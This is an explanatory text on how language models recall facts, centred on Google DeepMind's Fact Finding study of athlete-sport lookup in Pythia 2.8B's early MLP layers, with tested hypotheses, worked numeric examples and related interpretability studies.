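In the three-stage account, the relation works like a query that selects one attribute. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found a less selective process in Pythia 2.8B. The final stream vector is a sum, so apart from a normalisation step, the logit of "basketball" is also a sum, with a separate contribution from each attention head and MLP layer. A head's output is itself a sum over the positions it attends to, so they could also measure separately what each head takes from the subject and what it takes from the relation.

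Across 106 prompts and ten relations, some attention heads took at least ten times as much of their contribution from the subject as from the relation. These subject heads promote the subject's attributes whatever the question is. For example, one of them raised the logit of "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Relation heads, for which the ratio is reversed, raise the logits of many sports or many countries, largely regardless of the subject. Mixed heads do both. The MLP layers at the last token also promote many answers of the right type without favouring the correct one, so their role there differs from the enrichment at the subject's name.

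None of these contributions has to identify the answer alone. Suppose the subject heads add 3 to the logits of "basketball" and "NBA" and 2 to that of "Chicago", while the relation heads add 4 to "basketball", "baseball" and "tennis". If these five tokens are the only options, the subject heads alone give "basketball" a probability of 41%, and the relation heads alone give it 33%. Together they give it 89%, because "basketball" is the only token that both promote.

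The model's lower-ranked predictions fit this account. For the sport of Tom Brady, another quarterback, "football" ranked first, "golf" third, "baseball" fourth and "quarterback" fifth. Chughtai and colleagues found similar heads in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and other Pythia models, but they did not measure how much each mechanism matters, and they acknowledge that the ten-to-one boundary is somewhat arbitrary. Their preliminary results also suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models. The additive account keeps the enrichment stage but changes the description of extraction, because part of the selection happens only when the contributions are added together in the logits.

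The evidence for a broader separation, between recalling facts and reasoning with them, is weaker. Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, disabled components of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that seemed specialised for recall. Accuracy fell by 15% on recall questions and 2% on reasoning questions, but there were only 30 questions of each kind, so 15% is four or five questions. The paper's text also assigns recall to the early layers and reasoning to the late ones, but its table lists layers 1 and 2 as specialised for reasoning.

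### Reducing the circuit to five MLP layers

The lookup happens during enrichment. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) wanted to explain it neuron by neuron, using the 1,500 athletes and Pythia 2.8B. They first removed as much of the rest of the model as they could. The athletes played baseball, basketball or American football, and each prompt began with an example about the golfer Tiger Woods to show that the answer should be a sport.

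The Google DeepMind team started with several thousand athletes and kept those for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. They acknowledge that this filter probably introduced some bias. If the model guessed at random for a thousand unknown athletes, about 333 guesses would be right, and the filter could count them as known facts. The 50% threshold reduces this problem because a correct guess passes only if the model also gives it a probability above 50%.

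The team worked backwards from the answer, replacing each component's output at the last token with its output for an athlete in another sport and changing only the direct path to the logits. A few attention heads accounted for much of the effect, and they mostly attended to the end of the athlete's name. One head in layer 16 was especially important, both directly and because other heads used its output. The team multiplied this head's weights by the unembedding vectors for the three sports to get a linear readout that needed no training. This readout identified the sport correctly 98% of the time when applied to the residual stream at the end of the name, just before layer 16.

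The same readout was already about 90% accurate after layer 6. Later MLP layers still affected the answer, but the team thinks that they amplify the signal for a sport that earlier layers have already found. The team then gave the model only the name and replaced the attention outputs from layer 2 onwards with their averages. Each change did little damage, and MLP layer 1 was also largely dispensable. But disabling attention in layer 0 or layer 1 was catastrophic, as one would expect if those layers combine the parts of the name.

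| Parts simplified | Accuracy after layer 6 | Accuracy after layer 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear readout in place of the later layers | about 90% | 98% |
| Also the name alone and no attention from layer 2 | 85% | 94% |
| Also no MLP layer 1 | 81% | 90% |

For names of exactly two tokens, the team could simplify the start of the network further. In Pythia, attention and MLP layers at the same depth work in parallel, so MLP layer 0 receives only the token's own embedding and acts as a second embedding table. The team also fixed the attention weights in layers 0 and 1 at constant values. Those layers then do no more than add one vector for the first name to another for the surname. Leaving out normalisation, the reduced model is

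x₂ = a(first name) + b(surname) + c

x_{ℓ+1} = x_ℓ + MLP_ℓ(x_ℓ), for ℓ = 2, ..., 6

sport scores = P(x₇ − m)

Here a and b are tables with one vector per token, c is a constant, P is the linear readout and m is the average of x₇. The vectors in the two tables lie in different parts of the space, so the layers can distinguish "Duncan" as a first name from "Duncan" as a surname.

This reduced model predicted the right sport for 86% of the athletes in the filtered dataset. Random guessing among three equally common sports would give 33%. The 86% covers two-token names only, so it isn't directly comparable with the 81% in the table. Because of the filter, it measures how much of the full model's successful recall remains after the simplifications, and it provides little information about athletes whose sport the full model can't recall.

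The sum x₂ contains the whole name, but a linear readout could not in general recover the sport from it. Suppose that Adam Hill and Ben Cole play basketball, while Adam Cole and Ben Hill play baseball. Any linear score for basketball is one number for the first name plus one for the surname, plus a constant. The two basketball players' scores therefore add up to the same total as the two baseball players' scores, because each pair includes all four names once. This means no linear score can be positive for both basketball players and negative for both baseball players. After the five MLP layers, a linear readout works for most of the real athletes, so these layers perform the nonlinear part of the lookup.

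### Multi-token embeddings

Nanda and colleagues call the result a multi-token embedding. The early layers map a name of several tokens to a vector for the person, much as the embedding table maps a single token to a vector. This vector sits at the end of the name, and linear projections of it recover attributes such as the person's sport. The name-only test supports this description, because the model looked up the sport even when the prompt included no request for it.

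The team studied only one attribute of one kind of person, and it is a conjecture that the findings extend to other entities. The linear maps for capitals and other relations make this more plausible, but the failure with chief executives suggests that some attributes may not be linearly readable from a multi-token embedding. The team also suspects that the model recognises some athletes before the end of a long name, for example after four of its five tokens.

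A token's embedding is an entry in a lookup table, but the model has to compute a multi-token embedding. The reduction establishes what enters MLP layers 2 to 6 and what a linear readout can recover afterwards, but not how the roughly 50,000 neurons in those layers turn two name vectors into a sport. The team investigated that question in further experiments on the reduced model.

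## How five MLP layers look up an athlete's sport: two hypotheses tested

In the third post of *Fact Finding*, published in December 2023, Google DeepMind's team tried to explain how the neurons in MLP layers 2 to 6 of the reduced model turn the sum of two name vectors into a sport. The team considers the ambitious version of this goal mostly a failure. It tested two hypotheses, single-step detokenization and hash-and-lookup, and found strong evidence against the simplest form of each.

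### One neuron, two athletes

Suppose a neuron in layer 2 reads the sum of the two name vectors directly. Its input is one number for the first name plus one for the surname, and it fires when the total exceeds 1. Say Michael contributes 0.9, Tim 0.3, Jordan 0.4 and Duncan 0.9.

| Name | Input | Fires |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 1.3 | yes |
| Tim Duncan | 1.2 | yes |
| Michael Duncan | 1.8 | yes |
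| Tim Jordan | 0.7 | no |

The neuron fires on both basketball players, but also on "Michael Duncan", a name that gives no reason to expect basketball. Other numbers would fail too, for the same reason that a linear readout of the summed names fails. The inputs for the two real players have the same total as those for the two swapped names, here 2.5, so if both players exceed the threshold, at least one swapped name must too.

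A neuron used only for Michael Jordan, like the one in the two-neuron example, avoids this problem. It is an AND gate that outputs 1 for his full name and 0 for every other name. But storing facts this way takes one neuron per athlete. If each neuron is used for several athletes, either the errors have to cancel out across many neurons, or earlier neurons have to change the input so that it is no longer a plain sum.

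### Single-step detokenization

Detokenization is the process by which early layers combine several tokens into a representation of what they jointly name. According to *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025), Elhage and colleagues introduced the term in 2022 to describe early layers that map compound or multi-token words to a meaning. Google DeepMind's hypothesis is a much more specific version, in which each neuron acts as an AND gate for a set of athletes and directly outputs all the facts the model has stored about them.

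A neuron used for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would compute (Michael or Tim) and (Jordan or Duncan). It therefore also fires on Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan, and when the name is Michael Jordan, it outputs Tim Duncan's facts as well as Jordan's. But the model uses many neurons for each athlete and shares each neuron with different athletes, so the correct facts add up while the errors are spread across many other athletes' facts.

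For example, suppose that three neurons fire on Michael Jordan. The first also fires on Tim Duncan, the second on Babe Ruth and the third on George Brett. Each neuron adds 1 for each of its two athletes to the score of that athlete's sport. The first neuron therefore adds 2 to basketball, and the other two each add 1 to basketball and 1 to baseball, which gives Michael Jordan 4 for basketball and 2 for baseball. "Michael Duncan" activates only the first neuron, so basketball scores 2. A later threshold of 3 would keep basketball for Michael Jordan and reject it for Michael Duncan.

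This makes the hypothesis easy to test. If it is true, every important neuron should read the name tokens directly and write the facts directly, so a single wide layer could replace all five. The same neurons should also matter for every fact about an athlete, since each fact depends on the same AND over the athlete's name.

### Cutting the paths between layers

If the neurons worked independently, it would not matter whether layer 4 received the output of layer 2. The team tested this by cutting the path between each pair of MLP layers in turn. They replaced what one layer passes to the other with an average, but left intact what both contribute to the attention heads that later extract the sport.

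Performance fell significantly, especially when the path started at layer 2. The loss (the negative log probability of the correct answer) changed much more than the accuracy did. This is common when many components contribute to one answer. For example, if the probability of the correct answer "basketball" drops from 90% to 60%, the loss rises from 0.11 to 0.51, but "basketball" is still the model's top answer.

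The team treats this as weak evidence against single-step detokenization, because layer 2 might make the same fixed change to every name, such as doubling the surname's vector. Neurons in layer 3 would then rely on the doubled surname and give wrong outputs without it, even though layer 2 had computed no part of the lookup. If cutting the paths had done no damage, that would have been strong evidence for the hypothesis.

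### Nine facts about Michael Jordan

To test whether the same neurons help recall every fact, the researchers collected nine facts that Pythia 2.8B knows about Michael Jordan. These were his sport, league, team and shirt number, the state where he went to college, the year he was drafted into the NBA, the year of an Olympics he played in, the team he owned and the film *Space Jam*. One at a time, they replaced the activation of each neuron in layers 2 to 6 at "Jordan" with that neuron's average over all 1,500 athletes. They recorded how the log probability of each answer's first token changed, then correlated these effects across neurons for every pair of facts.

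The correlations were very low, except for a moderate one between the draft year (1984) and the Olympics year (1992), perhaps because both answers are years. Scatter plots showed no relationships that the correlations had missed.

Under single-step detokenization, these correlations should be clearly positive, because removing any of Jordan's neurons should make all his facts less likely, while removing a neuron that doesn't respond to him should have much less effect. They would not be perfect, since the neuron that Jordan shares with Duncan adds 2 to basketball but only 1 to *Space Jam*. The team mentions that other neurons might compensate for a missing one, which makes single-neuron tests hard to interpret. Such compensation would itself depart from the simple hypothesis, where each neuron acts independently. The larger weakness is that the test covers only one very famous athlete. It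 also doesn't rule out neurons that each output some of his facts.

Newer evidence from another model is more favourable to shared neurons. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, searched seven models for what they call entity cells, which are MLP neurons that respond strongly and consistently to one person, place or other entity. They used prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and ranked the neurons at the end of the name by

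S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

where z is the neuron's activation relative to its usual level on generic prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron was in layers 0 to 5 for 99% of 200 popular entities.

Multiplying the activation of Barack Obama's neuron by −3 reduced a normalised score for recalling facts about him from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump fell only to 0.996. For 131 of the 200 entities, suppressing the neuron caused a substantial loss specific to that entity. Yona and colleagues also replaced names with "X", gave that position the average vector for an entity, and activated the entity's neuron there. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, it ranked the correct answer among its top five predictions 63.3% of the time. Without the activation, or with another entity's neuron, the figure was 1.8%.

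These results suggest that in Qwen2.5-7B, one neuron can matter for several facts about an entity. A neuron in Pythia with a large effect on all nine facts about Jordan would probably have raised the correlations, so the two models may differ. The causal evidence was also weaker in the other six models Yona and colleagues tested. The methods differ as well. Multiplying by −3 reverses a neuron's output, which is a harsher intervention than averaging it, and Yona and colleagues used only two questions per entity. They also tuned the activation strength separately for each entity, which they acknowledge could make the 63.3% figure too high.

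Entity cells do not support single-step detokenization. Obama's neuron also ranked first for most misspellings and rephrasings of his name, and neurons for other entities stayed the same across acronyms and languages. A neuron computing a simple AND over two particular tokens would not respond to such variants.

### Measuring which neurons compute the AND

The team's most direct test asks whether the neurons that write the sport are also the ones that combine the two names. It uses a measure called non-linear excess. Let A mean that the first name is Michael, let B mean that the surname is Jordan, and let E be the average of some quantity in the model over the names that fit a description. Then

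excess = E(A and B) − E(B without A) − E(A without B) + E(neither)

If the quantity is a sum of separate contributions from the two names, the excess is zero. For an AND gate it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and for an OR gate it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

A neuron can have a positive excess because it computed the AND, or because its input already contained one. Comparing the excess before and after the neuron's activation function separates these cases. Pythia uses GELU, a smooth function that resembles ReLU, but the example below uses ReLU to keep the arithmetic simple. The neuron in the example mostly passes on an AND that earlier neurons computed.

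| Name | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 4 | 4 |
| Michael Smith | 0 | 0 |
| Keith Jordan | 0 | 0 |
| Keith Smith | −1 | 0 |
| Non-linear excess | 3 | 4 |

The neuron's own activation function adds 1 to the excess, or 25% of the final 4. The other 3 must come from earlier layers, because an input that only summed the tokens would have an excess of zero. If the four inputs were 1, 0, 0 and −1, the excess would rise from 0 to 1, and the neuron would have computed the whole AND itself.

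For the real measurement, the team combined about 100 first names with about 100 surnames. For each athlete, E(A and B) is then a single value, the averages with one matching name cover about 100 combinations each, and the average with neither name covers about 10,000. The team calculated how much GELU increased each neuron's excess, then multiplied that increase by the neuron's direct effect on the sport through the layer 16 attention head that supplies the linear readout. They added these products over the neurons in layers 2 to 6 and compared the sum with the total excess in the readout.

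The median ratio was about 23%, but it should be close to 100% under single-step detokenization. Most of the excess therefore passed through neurons whose inputs already contained it, so the computation has intermediate results. Neurons in layer 2 may still compute simple ANDs on the name tokens, but this result is evidence against the claim that they write the facts directly to the readout.

The 23% depends on several choices that the team calls subjective. One is how to treat neurons that never fire. Suppose the inputs for the four names in the table, in the same order, are −4, −2, −2 and −1. The excess is −1 before ReLU and 0 afterwards, so the neuron shows an apparent gain of 1 even though it never fires. To exclude such cases, the team set negative excesses before GELU to zero and kept only the neurons that still showed a gain. This might discard some genuine ANDs, because GELU gives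 slightly negative outputs for some negative inputs and the model could use them. Attempts to account for this still gave results far below 100%, and the team says informally that the result also held under other choices. It still advises against relying heavily on a measure built from differences of differences of differences.

### Combining the pieces of a word

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, examined a simpler case of detokenization in which the correct result is known. They took words that Llama2-7B normally receives as one token and split them in two. They then used cosine similarity in layer 30 to compare the model's vector at the end of the split word with its usual vector for the whole word. The similarity was 0.91 for "poor", split into "po" and "or", but only 0.48 for "error", split into "err" and "or".

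Pairs of this kind share their last token, so any difference between them at that position must come from the information attention brings from the first token. Copying layer 1's attention output from the successful split into the failed one closed 53% of the gap. For pairs that share the first token, such as "folder" and "food", copying the attention output closed only 1%, while copying the MLP output in the same layer closed 53%. Attention thus brings information from the first token and the MLP combines it with the second, much as in the circuit for athletes. Setting an MLP's output to zero did appreciable damage only up to about layer 3, so here too the computation is spread over a few layers.

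Busigin and Pinter also multiplied layer 1's MLP output by factors from 0 to 4. The average similarity rose smoothly from 0.78 at 0 to 0.95 at 1 and then declined. Because there was no threshold or step, they conclude that the layer does not do discrete key-value retrieval. However, they scaled the output after the neurons' nonlinearity. The output of a layer of strict AND gates could be scaled just as smoothly, so the curve is weak evidence about how the layer computed its output. The result is also about the vector for a word, which may take less memorised information to produce than an athlete's sport does.

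### Hash-and-lookup

The other hypothesis splits the five layers into two stages. The early layers turn each name into a code that is nearly at right angles to the code for every other name, even if the names share a token. The later layers map these codes to attributes. The team calls the first stage hashing, after functions in computing that give similar inputs unrelated outputs. The two stages together would correspond to a hash table, which uses such codes to retrieve stored data.

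Hashing solves the problem of the swapped names. Suppose "Michael", "Tim", "Jordan" and "Duncan" are unit vectors at right angles, each full name is the sum of its two vectors, and a basketball neuron's input weights are the sum of the vectors for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan. The dot product of these weights with each player's vector is 2, but it is also 2 for "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan". Now suppose early layers give each of the four full names its own unit vector, again at right angles, and the neuron's weights are the sum of the two players' vectors. The dot product is then 1 for each player and 0 for each swapped name. The same neuron could detect hundreds of basketball players if their vectors overlapped little enough.

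In the strong form of this hypothesis, the lookup stage holds all the knowledge about athletes. The hashing stage only obscures the structure of the input, and the team expected that even an MLP with random weights would do this reasonably well. The early layers should therefore process known and unknown names the same way, and the sport should become readable only once the lookup begins. The lookup could also use one neuron for basketball players and another for members of Chicago teams, which would explain why Jordan's facts depend on different neurons. The hypothesis is also consistent with the damage from cutting paths, since the later layers need the codes that the hashing stage produces.

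The team did not expect the strong form to be exactly true. Even if the early layers began as pure hash functions, further training would probably make the codes for known names more prominent and easier to tell apart.

### Does the sport appear suddenly?

The team trained linear classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from the residual stream after each layer of the reduced model. They trained each classifier on 80% of the athletes with two-token names and tested it on the other 20%. Because the dataset is small, they repeated this with ten random splits.

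Classifiers given only the summed name tokens were right about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Some name tokens probably have a sport in their embeddings, for example because they are distinctive to one famous athlete. The residual stream carries the tokens forward through every layer, so a pure hashing stage should leave accuracy at around 50% rather than reduce it to 33%. Instead, accuracy rose fairly smoothly through the layers. Since the test athletes were new to the classifier, the early layers must already add some sport information in a form that athletes share, which contradicts the strong form of hash-and-lookup.

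The rise was not completely even, as accuracy increased markedly between layers 4 and 5. This suggests that layer 5 specialises in lookup to some degree. One neuron in that layer accounts for part of the increase.

A comparison of known and unknown names also counted against the strong form. The team paired every single-token first name in its dataset with every single-token surname, then separated the athletes from the invented names. The MLP layers produced larger outputs for the athletes' names, even in layer 1, which the reduced model omits. The team found that layer 1 seems to help later attention heads recognise that a name belongs to an athlete, without helping to determine the athlete's sport.

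Some of the invented names must belong to real people, but spot checks online suggested this was not a serious problem. In their overview, Nanda and colleagues describe the difference in size as weak evidence, because a hash function could process names that come up often more efficiently.

### How far the layers break up the sum

One result does fit the hypothesis. If an MLP layer were linear, its outputs M would satisfy

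M(Michael Jordan) + M(Tim Duncan) = M(Michael Duncan) + M(Tim Jordan)

The team measured how far the real layers depart from this. For known athletes A and B, it swapped the surnames to get C and D, and also chose unrelated unknown names C′ and D′. It then calculated

‖M(A) + M(B) − M(C) − M(D)‖ / ‖M(A) + M(B) − M(C′) − M(D′)‖

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The ratio is 0 if the layer preserves the sum perfectly. It is close to 1 if the swapped names are no more like the originals than arbitrary names are.

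Most of the MLP layers scored between 60 and 70%, with layer 2 slightly lower. The residual stream, which still includes the original sum, rose from about 30% after layer 2 to 50% after layer 6. MLP layers are nonlinear, so their scores were bound to differ from 0. But when the team randomly shuffled the layers' weights, the scores were only 20 to 40%, so training has made the layers break up the sum more. This also weakens the idea that hashing needs no training. Scores for unknown names did not differ significantly from those for known athletes, as expected if the layers scramble any name.

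The test cannot show that scrambling is the purpose of the early layers. An AND gate that detects only Michael Jordan would also score 1 for this pair, because it outputs 1 for him and 0 for the other names in the formula. Any mechanism that treats a name as more than the sum of its tokens has to combine those tokens nonlinearly somewhere. The team adds that layers may also combine inputs nonlinearly where it serves no purpose. For example, sparse autoencoders often find features for the word "the" in mathematical texts, which could arise simply because a nonlinear layer received "the" and "mathematical text" together.

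### Why the partial form is hard to test

After these results, the team favoured a partial form of the hypothesis, in which the mechanism is mostly hash-and-lookup but the early layers already contain some readable information about the sport, which later layers strengthen. The evidence broadly fits this version, but many other results would have fitted it too, such as a steeper or flatter rise in classifier accuracy. The partial form does not specify how much sport information the early layers may contain, how differently they may treat known names, or where hashing ends. Calling the layers "hash-like" therefore describes a partial fit to the data, and the team has not identified a hashing algorithm in the weights.

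A better test would have to examine which inputs activate the later neurons. If these neurons perform a lookup, they should respond to something specific to each athlete, such as a code for Babe Ruth. Alternatively, early layers may already have encoded in some form that he is a baseball player, and later neurons may only amplify that signal.

A reader of the posts proposed another approach, retraining layers 2 to 6 with one athlete's sport changed and seeing which weights moved. Nanda objected that training for a new answer could add a stronger fact elsewhere that overrides or cancels the old one. Edits with ROME raise the same problem for claims about where a fact is stored.

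### The baseball neuron

The best candidate for a lookup neuron was L5N6045 (neuron 6045 in layer 5), which tends to be more active for baseball players than for other athletes. Its ROC AUC was 89.3%, which is the probability that a randomly chosen baseball player activates it more than a randomly chosen athlete from another sport does. Chance would be 50%.

The neuron's output also makes baseball more likely and American football less likely, through the attention head in layer 16. When the team replaced the neuron's activation with its average, the full model's loss on baseball players rose from 0.167 to 0.284, so the geometric mean probability of the correct answer fell from about 85% to 75%. Setting the activation to zero raised the loss to 0.559, which corresponds to a probability of about 57%. The neuron is important, but the model still recalls baseball for many players without it.

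The neuron partly amplifies a baseball signal that is already in the residual stream. The cosine similarity between its input and output weights is 0.456, so it tends to respond to the same direction that it adds to the stream. Its input weights also overlap with two directions that promote baseball through the head in layer 16, with similarities of 0.22 and 0.184. When the team removed all three directions from the input weights, the ROC AUC fell only from 88.7% to 83%. The neuron therefore does more than amplify the final baseball signal. It might look up individual players or read an earlier baseball signal that points in another direction.

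The neuron responds to more than baseball. On news articles it also responded to some other sports, such as cricket. On Wikipedia it responded to "External" in the heading "External Links" and to "goal" in a phrase about football goalkeeping. A reader of Google DeepMind's posts suggested that the neuron might partly signal the absence of American football, since that sport has no goalkeepers and the neuron makes "football" less likely. The team had not studied these other responses in detail.

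### The orthogonal-projection test

To test whether the baseball neuron responds to something specific to each player, the team tried to remove everything the athletes have in common. It kept only the part of each athlete's residual stream vector that was orthogonal to the vectors of all the other athletes. This removed about 60% of the dimensions, since the stream has 2,560 and there were about 1,500 other athletes. The neuron still distinguished baseball players using what remained, with a ROC AUC of about 60%.

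This result would be evidence for lookup if the projection had removed every shared signal, because the neuron must then have been using information unique to each player. But the projection can leave part of a shared signal behind, as one of the researchers realised after initially being excited by the result.

Two players are enough to illustrate the mistake. Let the first coordinate represent baseball, and let the players' vectors be (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). Each has the same baseball signal and a component of its own. Their dot product is 1 and the second vector has a squared length of 2, so removing the second vector's direction from the first gives

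(1, 1, 0) − ½(1, 0, 1) = (0.5, 1, −0.5)

Half of the baseball signal survives, although both players shared it completely.

Using more players may not solve the problem. Suppose each player's own component is r times as long as the shared signal and at right angles to every other player's. Projecting out n other players then leaves a fraction r² / (r² + n) of the shared signal. With r = 20 and n = 500, this is 400/900, or 44%. A neuron that only amplified a shared baseball signal could therefore perform above chance on the projected vectors, so the 60% result is compatible with both lookup and amplification.

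### What the athlete data can settle

Google DeepMind ran all its tests on one model from 2023 and one attribute, the athlete's sport, which has three possible values. The dataset has about 1,500 athletes, while the five layers contain some 50,000 neurons, more than 30 for each athlete, so many different mechanisms could produce the same answers. The model also uses these neurons to recall other facts, so testing it on athletes' names shows only a small part of what each neuron does.

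The two hypotheses also cover only a few of the possibilities. Nanda describes them as specific and based largely on his own intuitions about what the layers might be doing. In a later review he called the results "fairly negative", though he still valued the circuit analysis and techniques such as using linear readouts to distinguish where information first appears from where later layers amplify it. The team came to suspect that the lookup has few readable steps because of the nature of the task.

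## The argument that pure memorization has no readable steps

In the fourth post of *Fact Finding*, Google DeepMind's team generalizes its suspicion, arguing that a network performing a pure memorization task has no readable steps because the task offers nothing for such steps to represent. To the extent that looking up an athlete's sport is such a task, a better method would not have found readable steps in Pythia 2.8B either.

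### Microfeatures and macrofeatures

A task is pure memorization if known examples help with new ones only by showing how common each answer is. For example, knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers does little to help someone name Donovan Mitchell's team. At best, a long list of players and their teams shows which teams have the most players.

The team distinguishes two kinds of property of an input. A microfeature, such as being Michael Jordan, belongs to one input or a few closely related ones. A macrofeature is common to many inputs and could help a network to generalise. Some macrofeatures are irrelevant to the task. For example, many athletes have the first name George, but knowing the name helps very little in predicting their sport.

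Two sets of red and blue points illustrate the difference. In one, the points form nine clusters in a checkerboard pattern, so you can predict a new point's colour from its cluster. In the other, the points are scattered and each is coloured at random. Each point still has its own position, which is a microfeature, but the only macrofeature is the colour, which is what the network has to predict.

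### The argument

1. In a pure memorization task, no macrofeature available to the network helps to determine the answer. If one did, the network could use it to make better guesses about new inputs.
2. Over a finite list of inputs, every intermediate state of a network is a weighted sum of microfeatures.
3. In a network that only memorises, these sums have no simpler description as macrofeatures. Relevant macrofeatures don't exist, and the network has no need to represent irrelevant ones.
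4. The only complete account of the computation is therefore the lookup table itself, a list of every input with its output.

The neuron described as 3 × is_LeBron_James + 1 × is_Aaron_Judge + ... illustrates the second premise. Suppose a network has this neuron and one other, and outputs "basketball" when their sum is positive and "baseball" when it is negative.

| Athlete | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum | Answer |
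|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeBron James | 3 | −2 | 1 | basketball |
| Tim Duncan | 0 | 1 | 1 | basketball |
| Aaron Judge | 1 | −2 | −1 | baseball |
| George Brett | 2 | −3 | −1 | baseball |

Neither neuron separates the sports on its own. Neuron 1 is more active for Brett than for Duncan, and neuron 2 has the same output for James and Judge. Each column is a small lookup table, and training has set the columns so that their sums have the right signs. The table describes the network exactly, but it doesn't explain why neuron 1 outputs 2 for Brett, because the only reason is that the total has the right sign.

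The team points out that any network can be described this way if the list of inputs is finite. For example, a classifier of handwritten digits is a sum of lookup tables over the 70,000 images in MNIST, a standard dataset of them. But one of its neurons might have high values for exactly the images with a vertical edge on the left, and saying so would be far more useful than listing its 70,000 values. The second premise therefore holds for every such network, and the conclusion depends on whether the other premises rule out descriptions like the one about edges.

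The first premise also depends on the word "available". Many athletes share the property "plays basketball", and it predicts their sport perfectly, but the team excludes it because the network can't use it until the lookup has produced it.

### Rules of thumb

Few real facts meet the definition of pure memorization. The team describes many of them as "memorisation with rules of thumb", where known examples help somewhat but getting every case right still requires a list of exceptions. Adding "s" makes the plural of most English nouns, for example, but a speaker has to memorize "children". A network that forms plurals could well contain a readable step for the rule, even if the way it handles exceptions is unreadable.

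Such rules are common in the data used to study recall. According to *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, 510 of the 1,209 CounterFact statements that GPT-2 XL completes correctly probably rely on heuristics, such as guessing a nationality from a name. The paper also counts 365 statements about subjects so obscure that the model is unlikely to have memorised them, though the two groups may overlap. The researchers also invented names and collected thousands of prompts about these fictional people for which GPT-2 XL consistently gave a plausible answer across rewordings. The model could not have stored facts about people who don't exist, so those answers came from heuristics.

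The rules seem to only partly predict an athlete's sport. The linear classifier given only the summed name tokens did better than guessing, but far worse than the reduced version of Pythia. A cleverer rule might do better, for instance by combining the cultural origins of a first name and a surname. The team doubts that such rules could come close to the model's accuracy, and ignores them for practical purposes.

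Attributes can also predict one another. Suppose each point in a set has a random colour and a random shape, but 90% of the blue points are circles and 90% of the red ones are crosses. Storing the two separately takes 2 bits per point. Storing the colour and only the exceptions to the usual shape takes about 1.47 bits on average. Michael Jordan's attributes are related in the same way, since anyone who plays for the Chicago Bulls plays basketball. A network could look up his team and infer his sport from it. The team would then be a readable step on the way to the sport, but the lookup of the team would be no more readable than before.

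A commenter on the posts proposed that models might also exploit coincidences, much as people use mnemonics. In the text encoding base64, "VA==" stands for the letter T. Someone could memorize this as a separate table entry, or notice that "VA" followed by "T" spells VAT, the abbreviation for value added tax. The commenter offered no evidence that models do this, but the definition of pure memorization doesn't rule out a network linking one arbitrary fact to another that it already stores.

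### Properties that help only in combination

The third premise has a gap, because a property can be useless for predicting the answer and still be a meaningful step in finding it. In an earlier example, Adam Hill and Ben Cole play basketball, while Adam Cole and Ben Hill play baseball. The first name alone doesn't predict the sport, since one Adam and one Ben play each. Yet a network could first check whether the name is Adam or Ben, and then use a separate list of surnames for each. "The first name is Adam" would then be a readable intermediate result that the network depends on.

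Google DeepMind's team did find properties of this kind in Pythia. For instance, the residual stream carries the first name George through all five MLP layers. The team thinks this reveals little about how the network looks up the sport. That is a fair description of Pythia, where nobody has found a step that sorts athletes by first name, but it is a finding about one network and doesn't follow from the definition of memorization.

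Pure memorization does limit how short an explanation can be. If three sports are equally common and athletes' names carry no information about them, recording the sports of 1,500 athletes takes about 1.58 bits each, or roughly 300 bytes in total. Any complete explanation of the lookup has to contain those 300 bytes, however readable its other parts are.

A storage scheme can also be easy to understand even when none of its intermediate values means anything. For example, with random keys, each entry of the key-value matrix W = Σ_i v_i k_iᵀ from the explanation of ROME mixes contributions from every stored fact, but one line of algebra explains how the whole matrix works. Researchers have since hand-built MLPs that store facts according to known rules.

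The team accepts this possibility and suggests that a memorising network might resemble a model produced by bagging, a method that combines many weak classifiers. If 101 classifiers are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 98% of the time. Someone could understand why the vote works without finding a meaning in any single classifier. But there are very many hypotheses of this type and no efficient way to search them, and the team had just seen how easily a refuted hypothesis can be replaced by a similar one that is harder to test. The team also questions how useful the answer would be, since a network of weak classifiers has no intermediate results that a researcher could monitor or edit.

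### Evidence from small networks

The argument in the fourth post grew out of experiments with small networks trained on random data, which avoid the complication of rules of thumb. These were MLPs of one or two layers that memorised random binary labels for pairs of integers. In their overview of the series, Nanda and colleagues report that the networks were no easier to interpret than Pythia. They found neither sparse structure nor meaningful intermediate states, even though they knew all the data and could generate as much as they liked. When a reader asked about the experiments, they explained that they had left them out of the fourth post because the results were uniformly negative. Without details of the methods, it is hard to judge how thorough the search was.

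In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues at Anthropic had already found a case where memorization looks tidy. They used the same kind of network as in *Toy Models of Superposition*, which compresses an input into a shorter vector h and reconstructs it. Each input had 10,000 features, of which about ten were active, and h had only two dimensions. The earlier work had used unlimited data, but Henighan and colleagues trained the network on fixed sets of examples of different sizes.

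With small training sets, the vectors h for the training examples lay evenly spaced around a circle, while the directions for the individual features were scattered irregularly. The network had given each example its own direction, as it would a feature. A threshold can then separate an example from its neighbours, as in the earlier illustration with five sports around a circle. The gaps narrow as the number of examples grows, but longer vectors make up for this. With thousands of examples, the network arranged five of the features in a pentagon and barely represented the rest. Training sets of intermediate size gave results that were hard to interpret and the worst performance on new data.

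Adam Jermyn and Marius Hobbhahn independently replicated the main results, but Jermyn's network needed about 20,000 examples to learn general features, compared with 5,000 in the original. Jermyn also found that the network switched to general features once each feature had appeared in roughly ten examples. When he repeated one example five times in a set of 30,000, the network learned four general features and gave the repeated example its own direction in place of a fifth.

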